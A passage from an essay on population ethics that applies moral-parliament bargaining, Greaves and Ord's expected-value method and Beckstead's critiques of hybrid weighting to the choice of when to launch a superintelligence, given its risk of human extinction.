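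Bostrom mentions a "moral parliament" as one way to combine such views. A person unsure which theory is true imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain before they vote, so even a small group can get its way on what matters most to it. In the choice above, the presentist delegates gain only two years per person by winning, so they might trade their votes for more research on ageing, which could add far more years.

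The delegates could also bargain over when to launch. In the timing model, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 lowers the risk from 18.6 to 6.1 percent, but living people's expected remaining years fall 11 percent, from 910 to 813. Delegates for the total view would want at least this delay. Research on ageing would again be a good thing to offer the presentists in exchange, since Bostrom finds that effective treatments would make longer waits better for living people. A parliament with enough presentist delegates could still choose custody, but only if nobody offered them a better bargain.

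### Moral uncertainty

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. They multiply the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, and add up the results. This method involves no bargaining. They reject the rule that a person should follow the theory they find most likely, because someone with only 10 percent confidence in that theory could then have to choose an option they are 90 percent sure is much worse.

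This requires a common unit. Greaves and Ord observe that presentism and the total view seem to give wellbeing the same value and differ only in whose wellbeing they count. A natural choice is therefore to give a year of an existing person's life the same value on both theories. For someone divided between these two theories, 2 percent confidence in the total view then has the same effect as a weight w of 2 percent on future lives.

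That is roughly enough to reject custody in the choice above if a century of births is at stake. If Sagan's 500 trillion people are at stake, a confidence of about 1 in 2.6 million is enough. Greaves and Ord find more generally that as the number of lives at stake grows, their method increasingly favours the total view, or a closely related view that counts a new life as good only if its welfare is above some level. One of their cases is a risky act that benefits people now alive but makes human extinction more likely, and launching a superintelligence is an act of this kind.

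Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the method, since a theory they consider almost certainly false can determine what they do. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with that reaction. The common unit is also open to dispute. They show that multiplying one theory's values by a large number can reverse the result, even though the theory still ranks every outcome in the same order. If people instead scaled the two theories to have equal stakes in this choice, they would follow the more probable one, so someone 60 percent confident in presentism would choose custody.

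### Extra weight for existing people

Hybrid views give future people less weight than existing people within a single theory. In the same choice, custody would be better than a future with one more century of births only if a year of an existing person's life counted about 50 times as much as a year of a future person's.

Beckstead argues that every fixed weight has unacceptable results somewhere. Suppose a non-fatal disease will harm either many people now or more people later, and who those later people are depends on the choice. With a weight of one half, it would be better to let the disease strike later even if it harmed nearly twice as many people. A lower weight would justify even more harm. But with a high weight, hybrid views lose much of their appeal, which comes from the judgement that curing the blind is better than paying couples to have extra children.

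Low weights also create a dilemma about miserable lives. If the low weight applies to them too, it can be better to create a child who will live in agony than to let an existing person suffer a much milder pain. If miserable lives count in full, they easily outweigh the good ones. In a variant of his case of the mother, Beckstead gives future good lives a weight of 5 percent, and the risky option gives her child a 95 percent chance of a life worth 100 and a 5 percent chance of one worth −100. The good prospect contributes 4.75 and the bad one −5, so the neutral life is again the better choice. On the same view, if 5 percent of Sagan's 500 trillion people had lives as bad as the others' were good, the ordinary future would be worse than both the childless custody and painless extinction today.

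Another approach is to cap the value of the future instead of reducing the weight of each life. Beckstead describes a model of Temkin's that works like gymnastics scoring, where no performance in one event can earn more than ten points. Future happiness could likewise have a maximum value. But for custody to be better than a 15 percent risk of extinction, that maximum could be no more than about 20 billion years of life, which is what just two years of births contribute at full weight.

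Presentists' preference for custody over death is much easier to combine with other views. Suppose engineers can add a safeguard that turns a 10 percent chance of death into a 10 percent chance of custody. Each living person gains an expected 3.6 good years, which believers in the total view also count as a gain. If the safeguard has no other effect, both groups should want it. They disagree if it makes a good outcome less likely. Presentists should accept the safeguard even if up to a quarter of a percentage point of the chance of success becomes a chance of death. If Sagan's future is at stake, believers in the total view should reject it if the chance of success falls by more than about 1 in 1.7 million.
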